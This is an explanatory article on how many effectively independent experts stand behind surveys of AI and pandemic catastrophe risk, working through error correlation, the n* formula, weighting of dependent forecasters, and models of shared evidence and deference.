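# How many independent experts stand behind surveys of AI and pandemic catastrophe risk

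## Why can thousands of survey answers hold only a few independent opinions?

Many of the probabilities people quote for unprecedented catastrophes, such as human extinction through artificial intelligence (AI) or an engineered pandemic, come from surveys of experts. The organisers ask hundreds or thousands of people for a number and publish the median or mean. Averaging reduces error only to the extent that people's mistakes differ and cancel out, so a larger survey is not always much more reliable, though readers tend to trust it more. Experts who read the same papers, accept the same arguments and listen to the same colleagues will often be wrong in the same direction. Statisticians express the resulting loss of precision as an effective number of independent experts, written n\*. This is how many independent experts, each as accurate as the real ones, would give an estimate as precise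 as the real group's, and it can be just five for a group of a thousand.

The best-known survey of this kind dates from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people, 15% of those contacted, responded. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A random subset of 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Other respondents answered two variants of the question, with medians of 5% or 10%. A later round, from December 2024, came out in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the analysis covered 1,580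 respondents, and those asked the same general question gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%.

### What researchers think, and how large the risk is

The size of such a survey matters a great deal for finding out what AI researchers think. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers have a standard deviation of 23.0 percentage points, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. Dividing 23.0 by the square root of 1,321 gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the respondents were a random sample of the field, the field's mean opinion would very probably lie within about 1.2 points of the survey's mean, 16.2%. Four times as many respondents would halve that margin.

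The respondents were not quite a random sample, since 85% of those invited did not take part. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, addresses this worry in its *FAQ* (2025). The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and the median answer was still 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These are good reasons to believe the survey reflects the field's opinion fairly. That opinion is worth knowing in itself, since, as AI Impacts points out, people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried.

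None of this settles how close 16.2% is to the right answer. Grace and colleagues make this distinction themselves in a note on another forecast, of when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their confidence interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because, they explain, the larger sample had told them more about the average respondent's view. The respondents' predictions had not converged. The average view had also moved, with the combined forecast reaching a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the survey fourteen months later. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) similarly warn that the bars on a chart of milestones show how unsure the participants said they were, not how far off their combined estimate might be.

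Grace and colleagues quote a 2022 study in which several groups estimated the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions, had a median of 0.38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10% to 0.75%. General experts on existential risk had a median of 4.75%, with an interval from 1.9% to 14.0%. The intervals don't overlap, so they can't both contain the true risk, but each can still contain the typical opinion in its own group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher figure for the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, a mean of 50.5% before the event, on an adapted version of the AI researchers' question. Those people chose to attend, and they answered in broad bins more than two years after the researchers did, so the exact gap isn't very informative.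 A larger audience would only have given a more precise estimate of the views of people who go to such events.

Kauk's own study is the most extreme case. He put the researchers' question to 241 large language models, the kind of system behind AI chatbots. Their mean answer was 10.2% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The same arithmetic as before gives a standard error of 0.3 points, half that of the human survey, but that doesn't make the models' estimate of the risk twice as precise as the researchers'. Kauk says the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, including published expert polls. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like 18% of the time. Adding another thousand models trained on the same text would shrink the standard error further without adding any information about AI.

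### Error that averaging removes, and error that it leaves

An expert's error is the difference between their estimate and the true value. Suppose a hundred people read the same outdoor thermometer, which shows two degrees too much, and each also misreads the scale slightly, some too high and some too low. The misreadings mostly cancel out in the average, but it is still about two degrees too high. Those two degrees are a shared error, one common to everyone in the group, and averaging cannot remove it, however many people read that thermometer. Adding one person with a different thermometer would help, because that person has private information, meaning evidence or reasoning that the others lack.

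Suppose, for illustration, that some of this factory's thermometers run high and others low, with a standard deviation of two degrees, and that people's reading errors have a standard deviation of half a degree. A single reading then has an average squared error of 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. Averaging a hundred people's readings of one thermometer reduces this only to 4 + 0.0025 = 4.0025, so the other ninety-nine readings add almost nothing. If each person had a separate thermometer, 4.25 / 4.0025, or about 1.06 readings, would be equally accurate, so n\* is about 1.06.

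Real experts are in a better position than that, because each has read and seen some things the others have not, but the same principle applies. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limits on their combined precision tend to be "remarkably low".

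The error correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two people's errors are linked. It runs from 0, where the errors are unrelated, to 1, where they are identical up to scale. Measuring it takes more than one question. Suppose the thermometer readers return every morning to a different thermometer from the same factory, one of them two degrees high, the next one degree low. Any two readers' errors will rise and fall together from day to day. With the invented numbers above, ρ between them is 4 / 4.25, or 0.94. Measuring ρ for experts takes a long list of questions with known answers, to check whether people who were too high together on one question were too low together on another.

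A wide spread of answers to a single question doesn't show that the answers are independent, though people often think it does, because a shared error shifts every answer without changing the gaps between them. The hundred readers could have terrible eyesight and disagree by ten degrees, and the thermometer would still be two degrees out. In the same way, AI researchers can give answers from 0% to 70% that all rest on the same mistake. The wide spread does show that most of the individual answers must be far from the truth. AI Impacts accepts this, and adds that "this says nothing about whether as a group their aggregate judgments are good". Grace and colleagues likewise leave open how informative their averages are, since the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate. Averaging can achieve this if the errors are mostly individual rather than shared.

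One part of the survey directly measured an error that respondents shared. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of a question about high-level machine intelligence. Half were asked in how many years the chance of it would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half were asked for the chance within certain numbers of years. The date at which the chance reached 50% was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Because 1,714 people answered and the versions were assigned at random, the wording must account for most of the difference. The two dates are 17 years apart, so at least one group's average is off by eight and a half years or more. Doubling the number of respondents would not have removed that error, because everyone in a group read the same words. Grace and colleagues combine the two versions, which helps only if the two wordings push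 answers in opposite directions from the truth.

### What a catastrophe estimate is an estimate of

Measuring error requires a correct value to compare with. That value is simple to define for a temperature but not for the probability of human extinction, because extinction happens once or never and has no observed frequency. Portfolio describes the survey's percentages as expert estimates of an unprecedented risk, not calculated from measurable frequencies. Two targets for comparison are useful, each for a different purpose.

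One target for measuring error is the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An expert who says 10% is then off by 0.9 or 0.1. Researchers who study forecasts on ordinary questions, such as elections or inflation, use this target because they can look up the answer. They need many questions, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 10% was a sensible estimate. Some events surprise even people who made the best possible use of the available evidence. Two flawless forecasters with the same evidence would give identical probabilities, so their errors against the outcomes would have a correlation of 1, although neither had made a mistake. A high error correlation against outcomes can therefore reflect unpredictable events as well as faults that experts share.

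The other target leaves out the unpredictability. It is the log-odds that an imaginary judge would give after properly weighing everything that any of the experts knows. An expert's error is then the distance between the expert's answer and the judge's. This is the more natural target for asking what additional experts could contribute, since they can bring a group's answer closer to the judge's but cannot reveal what will happen. Nobody ever sees the judge's answer, so any statement about the size of these errors needs assumptions.

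Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9 and the log-odds are about −2.2, and at 1% the odds are 1 to 99 and the log-odds are about −4.6. Probabilities above 50% have positive log-odds, and at 90% the log-odds are about +2.2.

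The log-odds scale suits questions about evidence because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. An observation that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not doubles the odds, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds from any starting point. The scale also makes differences between small probabilities easier to see. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI researchers' 5% are less than five percentage points apart, but on the log-odds scale they are as far apart as 5% and 42%. However, the scale cannot represent 0% as a finite number, and by Kauk's figures roughly one in twenty researchers, or more, answered exactly 0%.

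Experts can disagree with each other and still share an error. Suppose three experts answer 2%, 10% and 40%, all relying on the same wrong argument, and that without it each would divide their odds by ten. Their answers would become 0.2%, 1.1% and 6.3%. Each answer would fall by 2.3 in log-odds, so the gaps between them on that scale would stay the same. A reader who saw only the original answers would see the disagreement but couldn't detect the shared error.

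### Where the dependence comes from

Shared evidence makes experts' errors move together because they see the same results and live through the same events, so anything misleading in that evidence misleads them all. Experts who start from different facts can still make the same error if they share arguments or methods, because a flaw in the reasoning affects every estimate that uses it. Deference, which means adopting or moving toward another person's estimate because that person holds it, spreads one person's error to other people's answers.

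The 2023 survey gives some reason to suspect all of these, but doesn't show how strong any of them is. Its respondents answered at the end of a year that had brought two widely signed public letters on AI safety and, as Grace and colleagues note, the launch of ChatGPT. Only 10.3% of them said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same median of 5%, which eases the worry that activists filled in the survey but is more ambiguous as evidence of independence. Someone who has hardly thought about a question probably has little private information about it, and their 5% may be a figure picked up from colleagues or just a small round number. Either kind of answer raises the count of respondents but adds very little to n\*.

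## How many independent experts is a correlated group worth?

Calculating n\* requires a model of how experts' errors relate to each other. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) presents one for a decision maker who wants to merge several probability distributions for the same unknown quantity, whether from experts, computer models or other sources, into a single consensus distribution. The general problem is hard because sources can depend on each other in many ways. It becomes tractable if the errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, because the decision maker then needs to know only how large each expert's errors tend to be and how strongly each pair of errors is correlated.

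In the normal model, each expert's estimate equals the true value plus an error. For a catastrophe, the estimate would be the expert's log-odds, because percentages stop at 0 and 100 and so fit a bell curve badly. The true value would be the log-odds of the imaginary judge who has weighed everyone's evidence. Each expert's errors average zero over many questions, either because the expert doesn't lean consistently high or low or because the decision maker has already corrected for it. Experts can still err together on a given question, as the factory's thermometers did when they ran high on some mornings and low on others.

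The consensus distribution is then another bell curve, centred on a weighted average of the experts' estimates. Its width shows how far that average is likely to be from the truth. Winkler found that the consensus is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence, which can be explained with a few lines of algebra.

### The average of equally correlated experts

The simplest case is equicorrelation, where all n experts are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation, ρ. If each expert's error has variance σ² (its average squared size), the covariance of any two experts' errors is ρσ².

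To get the variance of the sum of all the errors, add the n variances and then the covariances, counting each pair twice, which makes n(n − 1) of them. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If ρ is 0, this is just σ²/n, the usual rule for independent errors. A group of m independent experts would therefore have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent experts:

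n\* = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit this formula to Clemen and Winkler's 1985 paper. As n grows, n\* approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. When ρ = 0.2, the limit is 5, so a thousand experts have an n\* of 4.98 and a million have just under 5.

This example uses a panel of 44 experts and a survey of 2,778, the number who responded to the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The correlations are illustrative, not measured.

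| Error correlation (ρ) | n\* of 44 experts | n\* of 2,778 experts | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.8 | 96.6 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the extra 2,734 people are together worth about a sixth of one independent expert. Even at 0.01, which would be hard to tell from zero in most data, the large survey is worth about 97 independent experts. A correlation that hardly matters for two experts matters for thousands because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, and 2,778 people form almost four million pairs.

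Most of the benefit of adding experts comes from the early additions. Rearranging the formula shows that a group reaches 90% of its ceiling when n = 9(1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 21 experts at ρ = 0.3, 81 at ρ = 0.1 and 891 at ρ = 0.01. So a large survey can be worth running to get a more accurate average if the organisers have good reason to think that respondents' errors are almost unrelated. Otherwise, the average from a few dozen people would be nearly as accurate.

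Clemen and Winkler also found that the value of each additional source to a decision maker can fall rapidly, and that even an unlimited number of sources may be worth considerably less than knowing the true value. This follows from the ceiling, because with ρ = 0.3 the variance of the average never drops below 0.3σ², however many experts the decision maker consults, so some chance of choosing wrongly always remains.

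The formula also works when some pairs of experts are much more alike than others, as long as the experts are equally accurate. For the simple average, n\* is still n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], with ρ now standing for the mean correlation over all pairs, because the variance of the average depends on the total of the covariances and not on how they are spread over the pairs. The ceiling can change, however, because newcomers may change the mean correlation. Suppose there are two clusters of a thousand experts, with correlations of 0.5 within each cluster and none between them. Each cluster is worth about two experts, and both together are worth about four. Adding a third cluster that is uncorrelated with the first two would raise that number, but adding a million more people to the first cluster would not.

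Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, reached a similar conclusion, that m dependent experts are worth k independent ones, with k no larger than m. He could calculate k exactly in some cases and only bound it in others. He was concerned with the high positive correlations that experts typically show. If errors are negatively correlated, so that one expert tends to be too high when the other is too low, the formula gives an n\* above n. Two equally accurate experts with ρ = −0.5 are worth four independent ones. Large groups can't benefit much from this, because the mean correlation in a group of n can't go below −1/(n − 1), or about −0.01 for a hundred people.

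### Experts who differ in accuracy

Real experts are rarely all equally accurate, and a plain average may then not be the best one. The general formula for n\* assumes that the decision maker uses the best possible weights:

n\* = σ² · e′Σ⁻¹e

Σ is the covariance matrix of the experts' errors, with one row and one column for each expert. Its diagonal holds the variance of each expert's error. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance between the errors of experts i and j, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ, the matrix equivalent of 1 divided by a number. The symbol e stands for a column of n ones and e′ for the same ones written as a row, so e′Σ⁻¹e is the sum of all the entries in Σ⁻¹. That sum is the precision of the best weighted average, meaning 1 divided by its variance. σ² is the error variance of the single expert against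 whom the group is compared. If all the experts are equally accurate, σ² is the variance they have in common. Otherwise someone has to choose a reference expert and say which one it is, because the same group is worth more independent experts when the reference expert is less accurate.

*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) explains Clemen and Winkler's result using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two sets of numbers are relative to their expected random variation, including correlations. If the true value rose by one unit, every expert's estimate would also rise by one unit, which is the change e describes. The quantity e′Σ⁻¹e is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the old estimates and the new ones, so it measures how easily an observer could notice the rise despite the experts' errors. A shared error can look just like a change in the true value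 because it moves all the estimates up or down together, whereas private errors scatter them. A little correlation therefore does a lot of harm in a large group, whose errors would otherwise almost cancel out.

The general formula also shows how valuable an outsider can be. Suppose a panel has 44 equally accurate experts with ρ = 0.3, so its n\* is 3.2. An equally accurate newcomer joins, whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs. With the best weights, n\* rises to 4.2, higher than it could get by adding any number of experts like the original 44. Those weights give the newcomer 24% of the total. In a plain average of all 45, the newcomer gets only about 2%, and n\* rises only to 3.3.

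### Negative weights and why people avoid them

The best weights can be negative or greater than 1. Suppose two experts' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8. The variances are 1 and 4, and the covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6. Inverting the covariance matrix gives 2.78 and 0.69 on the diagonal and −1.11 off it. Each expert's weight is the sum of their row in the inverse divided by the sum of all its entries. The first row adds up to 1.67, the second to −0.42 and the whole inverse to 1.25, so the weights are 1.33 and −0.33.

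A negative weight means that the decision maker should adjust the first expert's estimate away from the second's. The second expert tends to make the same mistakes as the first but larger, so when the first is too high by 1, the second is too high by 1.6 on average. If the second expert's estimate is above the first's, the truth is therefore probably below both. Suppose the first expert gives log-odds of −3, a probability of 4.7%, and the second gives −1.5, or 18%. The weighted estimate is 1.33 × (−3) − 0.33 × (−1.5) = −3.5, a probability of 2.9%, which is lower than either expert's answer.

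With two experts, the less accurate one gets a negative weight whenever the correlation is higher than the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which here is 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the less accurate expert gets no weight. At 0.8, the weighted estimate has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the more accurate expert alone, so n\* measured against that expert is 1.25. Two experts with the same standard deviations and no correlation would also have an n\* of 1.25. A high correlation between experts of unequal accuracy can therefore be as good as no correlation, because the less accurate expert helps to reveal the more accurate one's error. This works only if the decision maker knows the correlation.

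Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990) object that Winkler's formula is optimal only for someone who knows the forecasters' variances and covariances, whereas in practice people have to estimate these, usually from earlier forecasts. Suppose the true correlation between the two experts is 0.8 and the decision maker has 20 past questions from which to estimate it. By the standard approximation for correlations, the estimate will fall between about 0.55 and 0.92 95% of the time. The second expert's calculated weight could then be anything from −0.04 to −0.64, even if the decision maker knew both standard deviations exactly. If the true correlation is 0.55 and the decision maker uses the weights for 0.8, the combined estimate has a variance of 1.24, which is worse than ignoring the second expert.

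Three experts can produce even more extreme results. Suppose they are all equally accurate, the first two have unrelated errors, and the third has a correlation of 0.7 with each of them. The best weights are 1.5, 1.5 and −2, and n\* is 10, so three people appear to be worth ten. The third expert's error is almost exactly proportional to the sum of the other two, so subtracting it cancels nearly all of their combined error. If the correlations are really 0.6, even the best weights give an n\* of only 2.1, and the weights for 0.7 give an estimate with a variance 30% higher than one expert's. A large n\* calculated from estimated correlations is therefore suspect if it depends on big negative weights.

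Evidence from actual forecasting is consistent with this. According to Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, weighted averages meant to account for accuracy and dependence tend to do badly in practice, and an important reason is that the estimated weights are unstable. They worked out how the weights vary from sample to sample for two forecasts, then extended the results to larger groups by treating a combination of many forecasts as a series of pairwise combinations.

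Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) also trace negative weights to high positive correlations, at least in the standard method, which uses one fixed set of variances and covariances. Forecasters usually ignore such weights or set them to zero. *Too similar to combine?*, the working-paper version of the study, accepts that this practice has merits but argues that it is not optimal. In the two-expert example, setting the second weight to zero means using the first expert alone, with a variance of 1. This is safe, but a decision maker with a reliable estimate of the correlation could have reduced the variance to 0.8 by keeping the negative weight.

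Equal weights avoid the problem because they don't have to be estimated. Under equicorrelation they are also the best weights, since nothing distinguishes one expert from another. They can still be a poor choice when experts differ a lot. In the two-expert example, the plain average has a variance of 2.05, twice that of the better expert alone, and in the panel of 44, equal weighting lost most of the information the outsider could have added. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, concluded that no single way of combining experts is best in all circumstances.

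For a survey about catastrophe, equal weights are hard to improve on by calculation. Calculating weights for a panel of 44 experts requires estimates of 44 variances and 946 correlations, one for each pair. If there are fewer resolved questions than experts, the covariance matrix calculated from past errors has no inverse, so the formula can't produce any weights without further assumptions. A survey organiser might reasonably give more weight to a small cluster that works from different evidence, but would have to rely on a judgment about the experts, because no record of extinctions could provide the basis for that choice.

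### Why a higher n\* can go with a worse estimate

Treating n\* as a score for the quality of a group can be badly misleading. Each expert's error has a shared part and a private part that is independent of everyone else's. Then σ² is the shared variance plus the private variance, and ρ is the shared variance divided by σ².

A group's effective number can rise when its experts get worse. If the shared variance and the private variance are both 1, one expert's error has a variance of 2, so ρ is 0.5 and n\* can't exceed 2. If every expert then becomes much less careful, so that the private variance rises to 9 while the shared variance stays at 1, one expert's error has a variance of 10, ρ falls to 0.1, and the ceiling on n\* rises to 10.

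The effect on a hundred such experts, with the shared variance always 1, would be as follows.

| Private variance | One expert's variance | ρ | Ceiling on n\* | n\* of 100 experts | Variance of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.17 | 1.09 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 50.3 | 1.99 |

The last group has an n\* of about 50, but its average has nearly twice the variance of the first group's, which has an n\* of 2. This is possible because n\* compares a group with one of its own members. The last group's average is as good as the average of about 50 independent experts who are each as imprecise as its members, and those members are very imprecise. In all three groups, the variance of the average can never go below 1, the shared variance.

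That lower limit, equal to ρσ² under equicorrelation, is the shared-error floor, and anyone who reports n\* should report it too. When n\* is close to its ceiling, adding more experts of the same kind would barely improve the estimate, and the floor shows how much error would remain. Suppose an enormous survey averages out at 5%, and the shared error has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. Under the normal model, with no other information, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the ideal judge's answer lies outside the range from 1.9% to 12.5%, whether n\* is 2 or 100.

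An organiser could raise n\* by recruiting careless people. Training respondents to avoid slips with probabilities would usually lower n\* while making the average more accurate, or at least no less accurate. A higher n\* is clearly an improvement only if individual accuracy stays the same or the increase comes from reducing the shared error. If much of the spread in the AI researchers' answers comes from carelessness or confusion about the question, their error correlation could be fairly low and their n\* fairly high, even if their shared error is no smaller.

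### Other effective numbers

Several other statistics look like n\* but measure something else. In 1978 work that Broomell and Budescu summarise, Hogarth studied how many experts a decision maker should consult. He measured accuracy by validity, the correlation between estimates and true values over many questions. In his formula, a group's validity equals the typical member's validity multiplied by √(n / [1 + (n − 1)r]), where r is the mean correlation between experts' opinions. Hogarth concluded that a decision maker adding an expert should look for one who lowers r, not simply the one with the best individual record.

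Broomell and Budescu call the two formulas essentially equivalent, because squaring the ratio of group validity to individual validity gives the same expression as n\*. But r in Hogarth's formula is the correlation between experts' opinions, while in Clemen and Winkler's it is the correlation between their errors. Good experts' opinions are correlated even when their errors are independent, because they all follow the truth. Suppose true values vary from question to question with a variance of 9, and a hundred experts have independent errors with a variance of 1. Their opinions have a correlation of 0.9, so Hogarth's squared ratio is only 1.11, although n\* is 100. The ratio is low because one expert already has a validity of 0.95, which leaves little room for improvement, but averaging still cuts the error variance to a hundredth. The forecasts that the thirteen *Time* magazine managers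 and sales staff made of the pages sold each year had an average correlation of 0.60. They may also have agreed partly because they could all tell good years from bad ones.

Leslie Kish's design effect comes from survey sampling theory. Interviewers often save money by choosing a few villages at random and questioning several people in each, but neighbours tend to give similar answers, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. With m people per village and a correlation of r between neighbours' answers, the variance of the survey's mean is about 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be in a simple random sample of the same size, and this factor is the design effect. For example, if r = 0.05, questioning 20 people in each of 50 villages is equivalent to questioning about 513 people chosen individually.

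Again the formula looks like the one for n\*, but the design effect measures how precisely a survey estimates the population's average answer. Visiting twice as many villages doubles the effective sample, with no ceiling until the interviewers have covered much of the country. If the entire population believes something false, the design effect doesn't change, because the mistake is part of the average that the survey estimates. The design effect could be applied to AI researchers, with laboratories in place of villages, and would correct the standard error of the field's mean opinion.

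Eigenvalue-based counts measure how many different ways a group's errors vary. Statisticians can break correlated errors down into uncorrelated patterns, such as "everyone too high together" or "half the group above the other half". Each eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is the amount of variation one pattern accounts for, and the eigenvalues add up to n, the number of experts. One common count, the participation ratio, divides n² by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It equals n if every pattern accounts for the same amount of variation and 1 if a single pattern accounts for all of it.

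When every pair of experts has the same error correlation ρ, the participation ratio is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ²]. With ρ = 0.3, it is 9.0 for the panel of 44 and 11.1 for the survey of 2,778, about three times their n\*. It is larger because it also counts patterns of disagreement that cancel out in the average. This makes it useful for describing how varied a group is, but not for judging how precise its average is. It also ignores the sign of the correlation. Two equally accurate experts have a participation ratio of 1.6 whether their errors have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, but their n\* is 1.3 at 0.5 and 4 at −0.5.

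## How do shared arguments and deference make experts err together?

The formulas for n\* take the correlation between experts' errors as given. Two simple models, one of shared evidence and one of deference, show how much correlation a given amount of overlap or copying produces. In both models, a change that makes every expert more accurate can make their average less accurate.

### Evidence that everyone has seen

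Zeckhauser (1968), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, described the basic difficulty. A group wants to pool the probability judgments of people whose experience partly overlaps, but nobody can sift the data to find the shared observations. Clemen (1987), in a later paper of the same title, considered a decision maker who believes that experts' opinions are dependent because the experts share information, and worked through examples with normally distributed quantities and with yes-or-no observations.

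In this illustration of the normal case, which uses invented numbers, a hundred experts estimate the same quantity, and each averages ten observations. The observations are equally informative, with independent errors of variance 1. All the experts share nine of the observations, and each expert's tenth is private.

Each expert's error has a variance of 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1. Any two experts share nine observations, so the covariance of their errors is 9 × (1/10)² = 0.09. The error correlation is therefore 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9, which equals the fraction of the evidence they share. The formula then gives n\* = 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.9) = 1.11, so the average of all hundred answers is barely more accurate than one expert's answer.

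Between them, though, the experts hold 109 distinct observations, the nine shared ones and a hundred private ones. Someone who could see them all would have as much evidence as 10.9 independent experts. Averaging the experts' answers loses about nine-tenths of that evidence.

The loss occurs because the average counts the shared evidence once for every expert. Each shared observation makes up a tenth of every answer and so a tenth of the average, while each private observation makes up a tenth of only one answer, or a thousandth of the average. The nine shared observations therefore get 90% of the weight, although they are only 8% of the evidence.

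Reweighting the experts can't fix this, since equal weights are already the best ones here. A decision maker who also knew the shared observations could do much better. Suppose those nine observations average 20 and the experts' answers average 21. The private observations must then average 30, because 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21. Pooling all 109 observations gives an estimate of 29.2. A decision maker who saw only the experts' answers would find them clustered around 21 and couldn't tell that the pooled estimate was so much higher.

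A smaller overlap also makes the average less informative. If the experts share five of their ten observations, their average is as informative as 1.98 independent experts, while their pooled evidence is as informative as 50.5. If they share only one observation, the figures are 9.2 and 90.1.

Spreading good evidence can also make a group's average worse. Suppose the hundred experts started with only their private observations. Their errors would be independent, and their average would have a variance of 0.01. Then they all read a report containing the nine other observations. Each expert's variance falls from 1 to 0.1, but the variance of the average rises from 0.01 to 0.09. Every expert was right to use the report, but the average is less precise because it now depends mostly on the same nine observations.

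Real evidence about AI or pandemics doesn't come in equal, countable units, so nobody could calculate ρ this way for an actual panel. But an argument that all the experts accept still works much like a shared observation. It enters every answer at full weight, while the experts' private considerations, which might have offset a flaw in it, mostly cancel each other out.

### The same cues, weighed differently

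Experts who have read the same things often disagree about which of them matter, and one might hope that this makes their errors more independent. Broomell and Budescu built a model that can test this idea. They start from cues, which are pieces of information such as a medical test result or a share's past performance. Every expert sees all N cues, and forms an opinion by taking a weighted average of them and adding some random noise:

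opinion = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_N c_N + noise

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The noise stands for misreading the cues or combining them inconsistently. In the symmetric version of the model, all cues have a variance of 1 and every pair of them has the same correlation, ρc. The experts' weights vary equally much from cue to cue, and the experts are equally noisy. The correlation between two experts' opinions is then

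r = [ρc + (1 − ρc)(1/N + (N − 1)ρwσw²)] / {[ρc + (1 − ρc)(1/N + (N − 1)σw²)](1 + δ)}

Here σw² is the variance of an expert's weights, which is zero for someone who treats all cues alike and largest for someone who relies on a single cue. ρw is the correlation between two experts' weights, which is high if they agree on which cues matter most. The noise-to-signal ratio, δ, is the variance of an expert's noise divided by the variance their opinion would have without it. The numerator is the covariance of two noise-free opinions, the square bracket below it is their variance, and the factor 1 + δ accounts for dilution by noise.

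More correlated cues and more similar weights raise r, while noise and more uneven weights lower it. Broomell and Budescu also say that more cues raise r, but in their formula this depends on the weights. If σw² stays fixed as the number of cues, N, grows, r falls. It tends to rise if experts spread their attention more evenly as cues are added, provided the cues are correlated.

Two special cases make the formula easier to understand. If both experts weigh all cues equally, σw² is zero, the top line equals the square bracket, and r = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 1/9, a value Broomell and Budescu use in several of their illustrations, r is 0.9. Without noise, r would be 1 regardless of the number or diversity of cues, because both experts would calculate the same average. At the other extreme, if each expert relies on just one cue and they choose different ones, r = ρc/(1 + δ). With the same δ and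 a correlation of 0.5 between the cues, r is 0.45. The experts' opinions are still correlated, even though they use different cues, because the cues themselves are correlated.

Disagreement about the weights usually lowers r less than one might expect. With eight cues correlated at 0.5, δ = 1/9, and experts who weight the cues in proportion to how they rank them, r is 0.90 if two experts rank the cues identically and 0.87 if their rankings are unrelated. If the cues are also uncorrelated, r falls to 0.71. Broomell and Budescu reached the same general conclusion by comparing how quickly r changes with each factor. They found that the correlation between cues had the stronger influence over most of the plausible range, and more so as the number of cues increased. Forecasters who emphasise different arguments may therefore be less independent than they sound if those arguments tend to look strong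 or weak at the same times.

Broomell and Budescu tested the formula on 16 self-described baseball experts, all of whom played in fantasy leagues. The experts judged the worth of 40 players from a few statistics. A few days later they judged a second set of 40, which included 20 players from the first set so that the researchers could measure noise. The researchers withheld the players' names so that nobody could draw on private knowledge, and gave four groups different sets of statistics.

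| Number of cues | Correlation between cues | Predicted r | Observed r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The predictions are close, but this was a fairly easy test. The researchers estimated each expert's weights and noise from the same judgments whose correlations they then predicted, and no group had more than five members. Correlation between cues also isn't the only factor that affects how correlated experts' judgments are. The second group's cues were less correlated than the first group's, but its experts' judgments were more correlated.

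These are correlations between opinions, not errors. Broomell and Budescu found little support for the idea that experts agree just because they are accurate, and their baseball figures allow a rough check. Averaged over all pairs in the same group, the experts' judgments had a correlation of about 0.75 with each other, and the average expert's judgments had a correlation of 0.66 with the players' true values. Removing the part that comes from the truth leaves (0.75 − 0.66²) / (1 − 0.66²) = 0.56. This is close to an error correlation, and a group with ρ = 0.56, however large, is equivalent to at most 1.8 independent experts. The experts in this study had not discussed the players with each other, so all of that dependence came from the cues and how people use them.

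### Following a leader

Deference also makes experts err together. A person's independent impression is the estimate they would give before adjusting for what others believe. Suppose 100 people each put half their weight on the same leader's estimate and half on their own independent impression. All the initial errors, including the leader's, are independent and have a variance of 1.

The leader's error has a weight of one half in every answer and so in the average, where it contributes (1/2)² = 0.25 to the variance. The hundred independent impressions together contribute (1/2)² / 100 = 0.0025, which brings the total to 0.2525. About 4 people answering independently (1 / 0.2525) would give an equally precise average, so n\* is about 4.

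That figure uses a person who doesn't defer as the reference expert. Each person who defers is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.5 instead of 1, because they have averaged two opinions. If the reference expert is someone who defers, n\* is only about 2.

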